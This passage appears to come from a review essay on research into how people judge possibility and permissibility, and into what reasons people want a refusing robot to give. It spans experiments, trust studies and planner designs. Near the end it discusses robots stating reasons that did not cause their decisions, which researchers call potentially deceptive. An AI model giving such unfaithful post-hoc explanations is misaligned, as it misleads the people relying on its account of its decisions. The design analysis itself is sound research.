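| Impossible | Zap the nuts from the cake | Fewer denials | More denials |

When hurried, people became more likely to say that finding a spare cake would not be permissible, although there is nothing wrong with finding one. Even then, they did not treat possibility and permissibility as completely the same question, since haste made them more willing to call zapping the nuts possible and less willing to call it permissible.

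Acierno and colleagues also measured how closely answers to the five moral questions were related. They calculated the share of people who said yes to each question for each action, then correlated these shares across actions for every pair of questions. A correlation is 1 when the shares for two questions rise and fall together in exact proportion, and near 0 when the share for one question doesn't help predict the share for the other.

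Suppose 10, 20 and 30 percent of people call three wrongful acts acceptable, and 5, 15 and 25 percent say the same acts should be done. The correlation between the two sets of shares is 1, even though each share in the second set is 5 points lower. If the second set were 20, 5 and 25 percent, the correlation would be only about 0.24. The correlation therefore shows whether the acts rank similarly on both questions, but not whether one question gets more yeses overall.

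Across all 240 actions, the average correlation between the moral questions was 0.970 for fast answers and 0.885 for slow ones. For the immoral actions alone, it was 0.829 for fast answers and 0.226 for slow ones. When people answered quickly, they ranked immoral actions in much the same order whichever question they were asked. With more time, they distinguished between what is acceptable and what someone should do.

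Two simpler explanations are that hurried people answer at random or that they tend to say no. Acierno and colleagues reply that random answers would have lowered the correlations, but the correlations rose. A general tendency to say no would change the average answer but not how the answers to different questions vary together. It should also affect answers about every type of action, but haste did not make people more likely to call immoral actions impermissible, and it made them less likely to call impossible actions impossible.

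The reply about random answers is convincing. The reply about a tendency to say no works only if that tendency is equally strong for every action. Suppose people say no whenever they run out of time to read, and some descriptions are longer than others. The longer ones would then get more "no" answers on all five questions, and the correlations would rise without any shared idea of what is permissible.

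Some of the drop to 0.226 may also be noise. The slow averages came from fewer people (262, against 322 in the fast groups), and Acierno and colleagues counted any answer given within 1.55 seconds as fast, even if the person had been told to reflect. Fewer answers make an average less stable, which lowers correlations, especially among actions that most people judge alike. Excluding those quick answers instead of counting them as fast gave similar results, but it left the slow averages with just as few answers.

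Hurried answers about possibility correlated with hurried moral answers at between 0.68 and 0.80, and with slow moral answers at between 0.53 and 0.71. Acierno and colleagues also tested these correlations for each of the five moral questions within each of the five types of action. Hurried answers about possibility correlated significantly with hurried moral answers in 21 of these 25 cases, and all four exceptions involved physically impossible actions. The correlation with slow moral answers was significant in 11 of the 25 cases.

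These correlations can't show which judgment influences the other. In 2017, Phillips and Cushman argued that morality limits what people first regard as possible, while the 2022 study argues that possibility limits what they first regard as permissible. Both patterns would also appear if hurried people answered both questions the same way, using a single rough sense of what people normally do.

### A shared first filter

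Treating "cannot" and "should not" alike may be useful. Someone whose car has broken down has an unlimited number of options, including hijacking the next car and levitating to the airport, and can't examine them all. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and found that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. On this view, people start with a short list that already leaves out most hopeless or wrongful options. Cushman told the Harvard Gazette that the filter might also help people behave well, since an option may start to look tempting once someone admits it is possible.

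The experiments support this only indirectly, because participants judged ready-made options instead of coming up with their own. Someone can fail to think of hijacking a car without believing it is impossible.

A robot could work in a similar way. Suppose Pepper has to bring Alice one of four computers:

1. A quick filter gives each option a single score for how promising it is, and drops the ones that score badly for any reason.
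2. If a good option remains, Pepper carries it out.
3. If none remains, or if Alice asks about one that Pepper dropped, a slower check examines ability and permission separately.

The filter would drop the laptop in Bob's heavy backpack, Bob's tablet and the office's heavy desktop, and Pepper would bring the office's spare tablet. If Alice then asked why it hadn't brought the desktop, the slower check would find that the desktop was too heavy but acceptable to borrow. That check still needs labels on norms and capability constraints, because the cause of a low score can't be determined from the score alone. A robot must also be able to recover options the filter dropped, such as an illegal U-turn in an emergency.

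This design is workable, but the psychology doesn't show that a robot needs it. People need a filter because they can't pay attention to unlimited options. A robot with a fixed list of fifty skills could check every one for both ability and permission before it moved. The human filter is also too unreliable to copy closely. At least half of the immoral actions got past it in the 2017 study, which would be unacceptable in a filter meant to keep a robot from scalding guests.

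Adults' ability to tell the two apart on reflection doesn't show that a robot needs two mechanisms either. The Harvard Gazette reports that Cushman compared the mind to two voices, an intuitive one that respects the laws of morality and a deliberate one that keeps to the laws of physics. These aren't separate reasoners for norms and physical limits, because people intuitively reject teleporting as well as stealing. The experiments recorded only people's answers and how quickly they gave them. A single procedure could produce the same results if it considered all the constraints at once when time was short and one kind at a time when it had longer, much as Kratzer's procedure gives different verdicts on Bob's tablet when its inputs change.

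## Experiments on which reason people want a refusing robot to give

Adults with time to reflect can tell an immoral request from an impossible one. When a request is both, a robot that refuses has to decide which reason to give. Hanson and colleagues raised this problem with the example of Bob's backpack and tested it with a simpler scene. They say no earlier work on robots had asked people to choose between a moral reason and one about ability.

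### A cup and a sleeping person

In each video, a Nao robot stands between a person who is awake and Gabbie, who is asleep. The awake person orders the robot to take a cup and push it onto Gabbie, drop it on her or throw it at her. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Throwing is harder for the robot than pushing, and hot coffee is worse for Gabbie than an empty cup, so the nine orders vary in difficulty and wrongness.

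The robot refuses each order in four ways, all beginning "I cannot do that":

- It gives no reason.
- It gives a moral reason. With the empty cup, obeying would be rude and "kind of wrong". With water it would cause distress and be wrong, and with coffee it would cause harm and be "really wrong".
- It gives a capability reason, which is its chance of failing to push, drop or throw the cup accurately (10, 50 or 100 percent).
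- It gives the moral reason followed by the capability reason.

Hanson and colleagues recruited 101 Americans online and kept the data from 97. Each participant saw three of the nine orders, arranged so that everyone saw each action once and each kind of cup once. They rated how wrong the order was and how capable the robot was of carrying it out. Then they watched all four refusals, chose the one they preferred and explained their choice.

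The experiment compared four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | When people want the moral reason | When people want the capability reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal informativity | Always | Always |
| Relative informativity | When it is the more serious obstacle | When it is the more serious obstacle |
| Primacy of normativity | Always | Only when the robot is very likely to fail |
| Primacy of capacity | Only in some cases | Always |

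The 97 participants made 291 choices. The next table sorts them twice, first by what the robot had to do and then by what was in the cup.

| Order | No reason | Moral only | Capability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push (10% chance of failure) | 8 | 47 | 5 | 37 |
| Drop (50%) | 7 | 40 | 3 | 47 |
| Throw (100%) | 5 | 45 | 5 | 42 |
| Empty cup | 8 | 42 | 5 | 42 |
| Water | 7 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
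| Hot coffee | 5 | 48 | 2 | 42 |
| **All choices** | **20** | **132** | **13** | **126** |

People chose a refusal that included the moral reason 258 times, or 89 percent of the time. They chose one that included the capability reason 139 times, or slightly less than half of the time.

These numbers rule out relative informativity and the primacy of capacity. Neither of the other two hypotheses fits well, although Hanson and colleagues describe the result as partial support for them. If people always wanted as much information as possible, they would nearly always have chosen both reasons, but they did so only 43 percent of the time. If they wanted the capability reason only when the robot was very likely to fail, they would have chosen it much more often for throwing than for pushing, but 42 of the 97 choices about pushing included it, compared with 50 for dropping and 47 for throwing.

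Hanson and colleagues tested whether severity affected people's choices by calculating *Bayes factors*. Here, a Bayes factor is the probability of the observed choices if severity affects them, divided by their probability if it doesn't. They treat values between about 0.33 and 3 as inconclusive. The Bayes factor was 0.00014 for the wrongness of the order and 0.00013 for its difficulty, so the choices were more than 7,000 times as likely if severity made no difference.

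### The reasons participants gave

Many who preferred the moral reason alone thought that a robot should identify wrongdoing and did not need to explain anything else. Some found this refusal more human because it showed concern for Gabbie. Others objected to the capability reason. One wrote that the robot's ability to throw things "should not be the decisive factor" in whether it throws liquid on people.

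Those who preferred both reasons often wanted the fullest explanation. Some wanted to know what the robot could do, and one pointed out that a user might later ask it to throw something away. Others thought the capability reason would discourage people from repeating the order. One participant expected the person to stop insisting once they learned that the robot couldn't do it anyway.

Participants disagreed about whether the capability reason weakens the moral one, as Hanson and colleagues had feared, or strengthens it. The experiment measured only which refusal people preferred, so it can't show who was right. A single researcher sorted the comments into themes, so they are useful as examples but not for counting how many people held each view.

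### How far the result reaches

Participants thought every order was wrong. On a scale from 1 (not wrong) to 7 (very wrong), the average rating was 4.7 for the empty cup, 5.4 for water and 6.5 for coffee. The experiment therefore has no case in which inability is the only reason to refuse, and the 89 percent result covers only refusals of wrongful orders. If someone had asked the robot to throw an empty cup into a bin, a moral reason would have made no sense, and presumably almost everyone would have wanted the capability reason.

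The capability reason was also worded oddly, whatever the chance of failure. A robot that refuses because it might not throw hot coffee accurately at Gabbie seems to accept hitting her as the goal. More people might have accepted "My arm is too weak to lift the cup", which suggests this less. A 10 percent chance of failure also isn't really inability, but that doesn't fully explain the result, since people chose the capability reason alone just as rarely when failure was certain.

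The instructions also told participants in advance that pushing would be "somewhat challenging" for the robot and throwing "nearly impossible". Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that participants were therefore judging explanations they didn't necessarily need. Someone who didn't know the robot's limits would learn more from the capability reason, so the experiment may underestimate how much people want robots to give it.

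The statistical analysis also puts all 291 choices in one table as if each came from a different person, although each participant made three. Someone who always prefers the moral reason adds one choice to each of the rows for push, drop and throw, which makes the rows look alike. The Bayes factors therefore overstate the evidence that severity makes no difference.

Combining the choices also hides how people changed their minds. The number who chose both reasons rose from 37 for pushing to 47 for dropping. If ten people switched to that answer and nobody switched away, chance would be an unlikely explanation, just as ten coin tosses rarely all come up heads. If 25 switched to it and 15 switched away, chance could easily explain the rise. The table would look the same in both cases. The number fell back to 42 for throwing, where the robot was least capable, so a steady effect of difficulty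 still seems unlikely. But following each person through all three choices would be a better test, and would also show whether the near-even split comes from two groups with settled preferences or from people who kept changing their minds.

The published table of orderings mistakenly lists the combination of moderate difficulty and major wrongness twice and omits the one that is moderate on both. If the experiment had followed that table, about a third of the participants would have seen hot coffee twice and never seen water. The results include exactly 97 choices for each kind of cup, so the mistake is probably only in the printed table.

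### When the robot simply fails

An earlier experiment, which Han and Yanco ran with Elizabeth Phillips, covers a case that the cup videos leave out, an innocent request that the robot can't carry out. Han and Yanco (2020) describe it in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*. In the videos, someone asked Baxter, a large two-armed robot, to hand over a cup that was slightly out of its reach. The 372 participants didn't know that the cup was too far away. The robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and repeatedly moved its arm towards it. In half of the versions it also shook its head.

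Participants wanted an explanation in all six versions. When the robot shook its head without moving its arm, they thought it was disobeying and wanted to know why. Otherwise, they mostly wanted to know why it had failed or what it was trying to do. The kind of reason people wanted therefore depended on whether they thought the robot was unable or unwilling to help.

Han and Yanco also sorted people's reasons for wanting an explanation. The most common, given by 98 participants, was that the robot hadn't done what they expected. Another 43 wanted to fix the robot or get it fixed, and 21 wanted to correct their own request. A capability reason helps with both; for example, someone who learns that the cup is out of reach can move it closer.

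Hanson and colleagues cite the same study for the view that a robot should explain its failures before its disobedience, and say their own result casts doubt on that view. But the two results are compatible. Nobody objects morally to handing over a cup, so Baxter had no moral reason to cite, and in the case of the cup thrown at Gabbie, fixing the robot would have made things worse.

People also seem to want only the relevant information in such cases. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people about a household robot that did surprising things while cleaning a kitchen, such as opening the dishwasher before it collected the cups. Participants rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave the key facts behind the robot's decision averaged 4.4. Adding an unnecessary detail about its next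 action lowered the average to 4.1, and listing many of the robot's beliefs lowered it to 3.9. Explanations that only named the action or the overall goal scored about 1.5.

None of these explanations involved a moral reason, so the study doesn't show whether people would consider a robot's weak arm a key fact or an unnecessary detail when the order is also morally wrong. Participants in the cup experiment split almost evenly on that question.

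### Naming the norm

Researchers who study how robots should account for their decisions distinguish explanations, which give the cause of an action, from justifications, which also identify the norms or values it upheld. Suppose a care-home robot goes through a resident's private room to deliver urgent medicine. It could explain its route by saying that the corridor was blocked, and justify it by adding that delivering the medicine mattered more than the privacy of the room.

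Bertram Malle and Elizabeth Phillips (2023) studied robots in moral dilemmas, where acting and not acting may both violate a norm. According to Hanson and colleagues, the study found that justifications preserved trust in the robot and reduced blame, while correct explanations that mentioned no norm did not. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments on the same question with 3,596 people in total. Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored trust more than explanations did, even when people disagreed with the robot's action. People could blame the robot for what it did and still think it generally competent to make decisions.

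This agrees with the cup experiment about the value of giving a moral reason. However, the robots in these dilemmas were choosing between norms, and justifications were compared with explanations that didn't mention a norm, not with statements of inability. So the results don't show how people would react to a robot that said "my motors are too weak".

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, built a program that can give both kinds of answer. In their example, a robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but can afford only one. It has a rule to bring home everything the person wants and a more important rule against shoplifting. It buys the glasses. When asked why it didn't buy everything, the robot answers that this was impossible. If the question is instead why it didn't leave the shop with everything,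 it answers that it could have, but only by breaking more important rules.

To answer a "why" question, the program looks for a course of action that would have led to the other outcome. If there isn't one, it reports that the outcome was impossible. If there is, it compares the rules that each course would break. The person can then ask which rules those are and why breaking them would be worse. The program can therefore explain the missing watch by an inability or by a norm, depending on which alternative the person asks about.

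Kasenberg and colleagues tested the answers by having 89 people read one of three versions of conversations with the robot. The first contained the program's full answers in ordinary English. The second had the same content, but with the rules in stilted wording taken directly from logical formulas. The third contained only short statements, such as "The alternative was impossible" or "The alternative would have broken more important rules."

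People who read the full answers reported a better understanding of what the robot meant and how it made decisions than people who read either of the other versions. They also trusted its ability to follow norms more than readers of the stilted version did. They trusted it more than readers of the short statements did too, but that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

All three versions distinguished between impossible and forbidden alternatives, so the experiment doesn't measure how much that distinction helps. Its results suggest that people benefit from hearing which norm was involved, in language they can follow. The full version was also longer than the short statements and included answers to follow-up questions, which may explain some of its advantage.

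### Replies that imply willingness

One argument for always giving the moral reason is that omitting it could suggest that the robot doesn't object. Jackson and Williams, in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, found a similar effect when robots ask clarifying questions. At the time, DIARC and similar systems asked for clarification as soon as they detected an ambiguity, before any moral reasoning. In one video, a person tells Pepper to knock over "the computer" in a laboratory that has two, and Pepper asks whether the person means the one on the left or the one on the right. Asking has little point unless the answer matters, so a listener may conclude that Pepper is willing to knock one of them over.

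Before and after the video, the 58 participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. Half saw a different video, in which the person asks Pepper to inspect the computer and Pepper asks which one. Compared with that group, those who saw the "knock over" video raised both ratings by about one standard deviation, a large effect (Bayes factors above 300). Hearing the robot's question seemed to make people less strict themselves, at least for a few minutes.

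But the two groups had also heard different orders, and hearing a person casually tell a robot to knock over a computer might by itself make doing so seem more acceptable. Jackson and Williams acknowledged this problem, and in their next experiment both groups heard the same order. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, a person alone in an office tells Pepper to steal the cash box. For half of the 80 participants, Pepper asks whether the person means the green box or the red one. For the others, it replies that it cannot steal either box because stealing is forbidden.

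People who heard the refusal considered the theft less permissible than people who heard the question did (Bayes factor 19). They were also much more likely to believe that the robot would consider it impermissible (Bayes factor about 12,900). The robot's reply therefore affected people's judgments, but nobody gave ratings before the video, so the question could have weakened the norm or the refusal could have strengthened it.

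The refusal came from a new version of DIARC's clarification program. The program simulates each possible meaning of an order and records whether that meaning is forbidden or infeasible. If several acceptable meanings remain, the robot asks about only those. If one remains, the robot assumes the person meant it. If none remains, the robot explains what is wrong with each. For example, if a person asks for "the vase" and one of two vases is too fragile for the robot to touch, the person will get the other one, with an explanation.

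Jackson, Wen and Williams argue in *Tact in Noncompliance* that a robot should raise moral grounds even when physical inability is the more immediate obstacle, so that it doesn't seem to condone the order. This is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it. Pepper asked a question or gave a moral refusal, and never said that the cash boxes were too heavy. Adding a third group who heard Pepper say so would show whether that reply weakens the norm against stealing, as the question seems to. The cup experiment shows that people seldom prefer a reply about physical inability, but it doesn't show that such a reply changes what they think is permissible.

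### How strongly to object

The severity of an order may affect how a robot should phrase its moral reason, even if it doesn't affect whether people want to hear one. In the experiment by Jackson, Wen and Williams, a robot called Pepper teaches two students to play the game Battleship. When one leaves the room, the other asks for a hint about how to win, or asks Pepper to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper either mildly asks whether the student should be requesting this or gives a rebuke, "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"

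Each of the 58 participants saw all four combinations. They thought the rebuke was much too harsh for the student who wanted a hint, and only this combination clearly made them like the robot less. The rebuke seemed about right for the student who asked about the wallet. The mild reply seemed too weak for that student, but the evidence for this was inconclusive.

This may help explain why severity had no effect in the cup experiment. The robot had already matched its moral reason to the severity of the order, calling it "kind of wrong" to push an empty cup onto someone and "really wrong" to push hot coffee onto them. If it had said "really wrong" for the empty cup too, more people might have preferred a different refusal.

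Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don't Ask Such Things*, found less benefit from matching the reply to the offence. They showed 200 people videos of a robot that receives four improper requests, ranging from tampering with a teammate's payment code to playing a prank on them. The robot replies in one of four styles: blunt, formal and apologetic, chummy, or vaguely hinting. Participants rated the blunt and formal replies as more effective than the others, whatever the request. On a scale from 1 to 7, they averaged 5.2 and 5.1, against 4.6 for the chummy reply and 4.1 for the hint. This is evidence against the idea that each offence has its own best style, though Mott and colleagues suggest that a wider range of offences might have shown an advantage for matching.

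One participant complained that some of the indirect replies didn't make clear whether the robot meant yes or no. Such a reply would fail as a refusal even if it alluded to the right norm.

### Trust after a refusal

Giving a reason can also affect whether people want to rely on the robot afterwards. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, asked 55 volunteers from two US Navy research centres to compare two warehouse robots. Both robots carry out a first order correctly. Someone off-site then tells each to put a pallet where it would block an emergency exit. One robot obeys, and the other refuses because blocking the exit would violate safety regulations.

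Participants trusted the refusing robot more on every overall measure. The table gives some of the averages.

| Measure | Obedient robot | Refusing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its performance (0–5) | 3.62 | 4.27 |
| Trust in its morals (0–5) | 3.46 | 4.26 |
| Willingness to rely on it (1–7) | 2.86 | 4.38 |
| "Trustworthy" (0–5) | 2.84 | 3.75 |

People gave the obedient robot higher scores for following directions. Briggs and Wasylyshyn also report that people found the refusing robot less predictable, as in an earlier study of theirs, but here the difference was small compared with how much the answers varied.

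The refusing robot always gave its reason, so the experiment can't separate the effect of refusing from the effect of explaining why. On one trust scale, the robot's largest advantage was on the item about providing appropriate information, which suggests that the explanation helped. But the robot was physically able to block the exit, and nobody heard it refuse on the grounds that it was unable to do something. It was also right about the danger. Briggs and Wasylyshyn note that a robot that sometimes refused without good cause, or overlooked real hazards, might lose the advantage.

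Refusing can also reduce trust. *When Robots Say No: Temporal Trust Recovery Through Explanation* (2025) reports an experiment in which robots declined to help during a mission. Trust initially fell by about the same amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better when the robot had given an explanation. A good reason may therefore do little to prevent annoyance at first but still make people more willing to work with the robot later.

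*Beyond Justification* (Briggs and Wasylyshyn, 2026) reports that a robot may seem more trustworthy when it adds "constructive elaborations" to its reason for refusing. In the cup experiment, too, nearly half of the choices were for a refusal that went beyond the moral reason, although it added a statement about what the robot could do.

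## What a preference for moral reasons implies about a robot's design

In the cup experiment, nearly nine in ten choices were for a refusal that included the moral reason, and fewer than half were for one that included the capability reason. Hanson and colleagues draw a conclusion from this about how to design a robot's reasoning, and they state it more strongly as their paper goes on. In the introduction, they write that if people prefer one kind of information, different mechanisms for norms and for feasibility "may be needed". Under design implications, they recommend "potential distinct" methods of representation and reasoning. In the conclusion, they write that the findings underscore a need to reason about the two in "fundamentally different ways".

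Nothing in the body of the paper supports the stronger wording. Participants watched recorded videos, which could have been made with any program that produced the right sentence. Hanson and colleagues also call for technical research into the mechanisms such refusals require, so they leave the question partly open. Read literally, their last sentence makes a claim about how roboticists should think, which is weaker than a claim about how robots should compute.

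### The missing premises

Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. People want a refusing robot to give its moral reason whenever it has one, and its capability reason only sometimes.
2. A robot should give the reasons people want.
3. To do that, it must treat norms and capability constraints differently somewhere in its program.
4. The difference must lie in how it represents them and reasons about them, and can't lie only in how it chooses its words.

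The experiment supports premise 1, at least for orders that are plainly wrong.

Premise 2 is plausible, but people don't always benefit from the explanations they like. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, had 131 people plan a family's afternoon with more activities than time. About half could ask questions in their own words and got answers worded by a language model. The others chose from a fixed list of questions and got template answers. The language model group rated the explanations as more helpful, but their plans were not clearly better, averaging 20.8 out of 27 against 20.5. Moral reasons have more in their favor than people's preference for them, since the robot's reply in Jackson and Williams's experiment affected how permissible people considered a theft.

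The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and the experiment provides no evidence for or against it. Meteorologists don't need separate physics for rain and wind just because television viewers might want a forecaster to mention rain every day and wind only when it is strong.

The inference also depends on how lopsided people's preference is, which has little to do with how a program computes either reason. If people had wanted both reasons equally, the rule in the introduction would give no grounds for different mechanisms, even though the robot would still have to find both reasons and need a way to represent violations of norms. If people had preferred to hear about motors, the rule would again favour different mechanisms.

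### What it takes to give a moral reason

If a designer wants Pepper to tell Alice, reliably, that taking Bob's backpack would be wrong, Pepper's program has to work that out. A robot that added "and that would be wrong" to every refusal would have done well in the cup experiment, where every order was wrong, but it would also reproach Alice for asking it to carry her own heavy bag. Hanson and colleagues rightly point out that the robot must have computed the information by the time it refuses, but this doesn't require separating moral norms from physical limits. With only an unlabelled precondition that the backpack must belong to the person asking, the program can find that the condition fails.

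Pepper also has to identify the failed condition as a norm, and this requirement does follow from the preference. People nearly always want the moral reason and often don't want the other, so Pepper needs separate labels to sort them. If people always wanted every reason, Pepper would not need these labels, because a designer could attach a ready-made sentence to each precondition and Pepper could recite the sentences for all those that failed.

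Slavkovik and colleagues give a reason to go a little further. They want a robot that refuses an infeasible task to give a trace of what it attempted and what happened, and one that refuses a wrongful task to cite the norm and the reason the norm exists. The program therefore needs to store each norm's purpose, whereas a weight limit has no purpose to store. This is a modest case for separate representations, but it depends on what makes a good justification, which the cup experiment didn't measure.

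Finally, Pepper has to keep looking for norms after it finds that its motors are too weak. A designer can make the mistake of stopping the search too early whether the robot has one reasoner or two.

### Two ways to build Pepper

In one design, Pepper has a single solver. Let *d* mean that Alice gets the backpack and *c* that Pepper carries it:

| Label | Constraint | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Alice gets the backpack | *d* |
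| Task | To deliver it, Pepper must carry it | *d* → *c* |
| Capability | It is over Pepper's weight limit | ¬*c* |
| Norm | Bob hasn't agreed to lend it | ¬*c* |

The last two formulas differ only in their labels. A program that lists every minimal unsatisfiable core finds two, one with the capability constraint and one with the norm. A few more lines of code can then make the robot always mention a norm, and also mention a capability constraint if the user likes to hear about them. Pepper can now give any of the refusals that participants chose, using one language and one reasoner. Jackson and colleagues had already built much of this. Their planner returns only one core, but it keeps its result available to the robot's dialogue components until the next request for a plan.

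In the other design, Pepper has two reasoners that share nothing: a program that calculates the load on its arm motors and a theorem prover for obligations. The motor program runs first and finds that the arm is too weak, so Pepper refuses without running the theorem prover and tells Alice only about the motors. Real designs come close to this. The robots that Scheutz and colleagues describe consider general norms only "if all the above checks go through", and Slavkovik and colleagues suggest checking feasibility first, then safety, norms and efficiency.

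| | Stops at the first obstacle | Looks for every obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **One solver with labels** | Gives whichever reason it finds first | Can give both reasons |
| **Two reasoners, motors first** | Gives only the weak motors | Can give both reasons |

Separate reasoners are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the refusals people prefer. If Pepper checked norms before motors, it would give the moral reason. But if it stopped at the first obstacle, it would never mention its motors, although nearly half of the choices favoured mentioning them.

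### Objecting to what the robot cannot do

If Pepper tells Alice that taking the backpack would be wrong, she will infer that it would refuse even if its arms were stronger. To make sure this is true, Pepper has to check a plan it can't carry out against its norms.

A robot that only predicts what would really happen can miss moral objections to an action. In the cup experiment, the robot was certain to fail if it tried to throw hot coffee accurately at Gabbie. A program that simulated the attempt might predict that the coffee would land on the floor and leave Gabbie unharmed, and so find no moral objection. To detect the harm, it would have to simulate a successful throw.

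A designer can handle this by relaxing the capability constraints and solving the problem again. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann (2022), in *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, give a general definition. If Π(*T*) is the set of plans that solve a task *T*, then *T*′ is a relaxed version of *T* when

Π(*T*) ⊆ Π(*T*′)

Every plan that worked before still works, and others may too. If even *T*′ has no plan, there is another obstacle besides the constraints that the designer relaxed.

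After refusing, Pepper could plan three more times: without its capability limits, without its norms, and without either. The run without either is a control. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, note that a planner may fail simply because its description of the task is incomplete or incorrect. If Pepper has no record of where the backpack is, the control run will fail as well, and the other runs will show nothing about norms or motors. If the control run finds a plan, the other two runs identify the obstacle:

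| Plan without the limits? | Plan without the norms? | What blocks the order | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Norms, and also limits | Bring Bob's backpack |
| No | Yes | Norms | Bring Bob's tablet |
| Yes | No | Limits | Bring the office's desktop |
| Yes | Yes | Only the two together | Bring any computer, when only Bob's tablet and the office's desktop are available |

This takes fewer runs than listing every core, but Pepper still needs a core from the run without physical limits to identify which norm to cite.

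The designer can remove too few physical limits. Suppose the office's desktop is in a locked study and Pepper can't open the door. If the designer removes the weight limit but forgets the lock, the run without limits still finds no plan. Without the control run, Pepper would then raise a moral objection to fetching a computer that anyone may use. But the lock also makes the control run fail, which shows that the failure to find a plan is no evidence about norms. The method in *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), which looks for necessary subgoals that the planner can't reach, could also help. Here it could identify entering the study as such a subgoal, which would lead the designer to the lock.

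Ignoring too many limits is also a problem. Suppose Bob is on a flight and Pepper can't reach him. If the planner ignores that limit too, it may find a plan in which Pepper calls Bob, gets his permission and brings the backpack. Pepper would then report no moral objection to Alice's order.

Relaxing constraints as little as possible is safer. Eifler and colleagues look for the smallest changes that would remove a conflict. In one example, a rover can't upload two of its samples because the upload period is too short. It would have to begin three time units earlier or end one unit later. Pepper could similarly set its norms aside, find the smallest increase in strength that would let it carry the backpack, and then apply the norms to a robot with that strength. Bob would still be on his flight, so every plan would involve taking his backpack without permission.

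There may be several minimal changes that would let the robot do the job, such as giving it a stronger arm or a trolley, and the norms may rule out only some of them. In that case, "It would be wrong" is too strong, and the robot should say which way of doing the job it objects to.

Changing what a robot can do may also change which norms apply to it. An unsteady robot shouldn't carry hot soup over a baby, but a steady one might be allowed to. If the objection disappears when the planner assumes a steadier arm, the robot should mention both its unsteady arm and the risk to the baby when it refuses. Greater ability can also bring new duties. A robot strong enough to lift a patient off the floor may have to stop and help her instead of driving past with a magazine. Some plans that were acceptable for the weaker robot are then unacceptable for the stronger one, so the stronger robot's task no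 longer fits the definition of a relaxed task.

That also affects how much computation the method needs. Even the small rover example has 25 possible upload periods, counting the original one. Eifler and colleagues reduce the computation by reusing results, since any combination of goals the rover can achieve under one set of limits is also achievable under looser ones. This shortcut would fail if the robot's duties grew with its strength. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) adds that relaxation is harder in problems with times and quantities, because a program could loosen numbers, preconditions or durations. It proposes loosening only the constraints that the user's question introduced, which keeps the search smaller.

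Scheutz and colleagues point out that people often want a robot to act at once, without long hypothetical reasoning. They suggest that a robot short of time could tell the person that it hasn't considered everything. Pepper might answer that its motors are too weak and that it hasn't checked whether the errand would be acceptable. This answer is less informative than a moral reason, but it gives Alice less cause to think Pepper approves of the errand.

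### Deciding what to do and choosing what to say

Pepper needs only one obstacle to decide to refuse. The preferences in the cup experiment bear only on the separate choice of what to tell Alice. In larger problems, explanations have to be selective. Fouilhé and colleagues asked people to plan an afternoon with 19 goals, which had 224 minimal conflicts between them and 313 minimal ways to resolve all the conflicts. They suggest that giving several explanations may be best when any one of several causes would have been enough on its own, as with Bob's backpack.

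The right selection of reasons also depends on the question. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that answers to "Why?" correspond to minimal unsatisfiable cores, while answers to "Why not?" correspond to minimal correction sets. If Alice asks why Pepper refused, either the weak motors or Bob's rights is enough to explain it. If she asks what would have to change before Pepper brought her the backpack, the answer must include both stronger motors and Bob's permission, and mentioning only the motors would mislead her.

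A robot may sometimes have good grounds to leave out a true reason. Scheutz and colleagues warn that if a robot reveals whom it trusts, it could help someone impersonate that person.

Letting people's preferences about explanations influence the decision itself is riskier. Kuzmenko and Shvai test one rule that uses a model fitted to people's ratings both to judge when a risk justifies refusing and to choose the style of the refusal. If people's tastes changed and the designer refitted the model, the robot might start lifting crates that it used to refuse to lift. Under another of their rules, the robot refuses whenever the estimated risk exceeds a fixed threshold that doesn't depend on ratings.

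### Whether the stated reason must be the cause

Suppose Pepper decides to refuse because its motors are too weak. It then checks its norms and tells Alice that it can't bring the backpack because that would be wrong. The norm played no part in the decision. Scheutz and colleagues criticise neural networks for explanations of this kind, which are constructed afterwards and may not describe what drove the system's behaviour. They consider such explanations potentially deceptive.

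A reason can be true and worth giving even if it didn't cause the refusal. A shopkeeper closing for the night can honestly tell a fifteen-year-old that he wouldn't sell him beer in the morning either. Similarly, if Pepper's arms are too weak to carry out an order, the robot can still honestly give a moral objection if it would refuse with stronger arms. Engineers can test this by giving a simulated Pepper stronger arms and repeating the order.

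Pepper will pass that test reliably only if the norms it cites also control its actions. If the program that writes its refusals uses a separate list of norms, Pepper may state objections that it would never act on. In this respect a robot needs less separation, because its decisions and explanations should draw on the same list of norms.

The wording of a refusal also matters. In the cup experiment, every refusal that gave a reason used "because", which suggests that the reason caused the refusal. The sentence "I can't carry it, and it would be wrong even if I could" is accurate whichever check came first. If a single solver lists both cores before Pepper answers, the order in which it found them hardly matters.

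A language model may also introduce errors when it turns the formal reasons into sentences. Fouilhé and colleagues reviewed 100 of their users' questions and found that the model had interpreted 91 correctly, but they didn't measure whether its summaries of the answers were accurate. A summary that changed "I must not" to "I can't" would lose the distinction the labels were meant to preserve.

### The case for separation anyway

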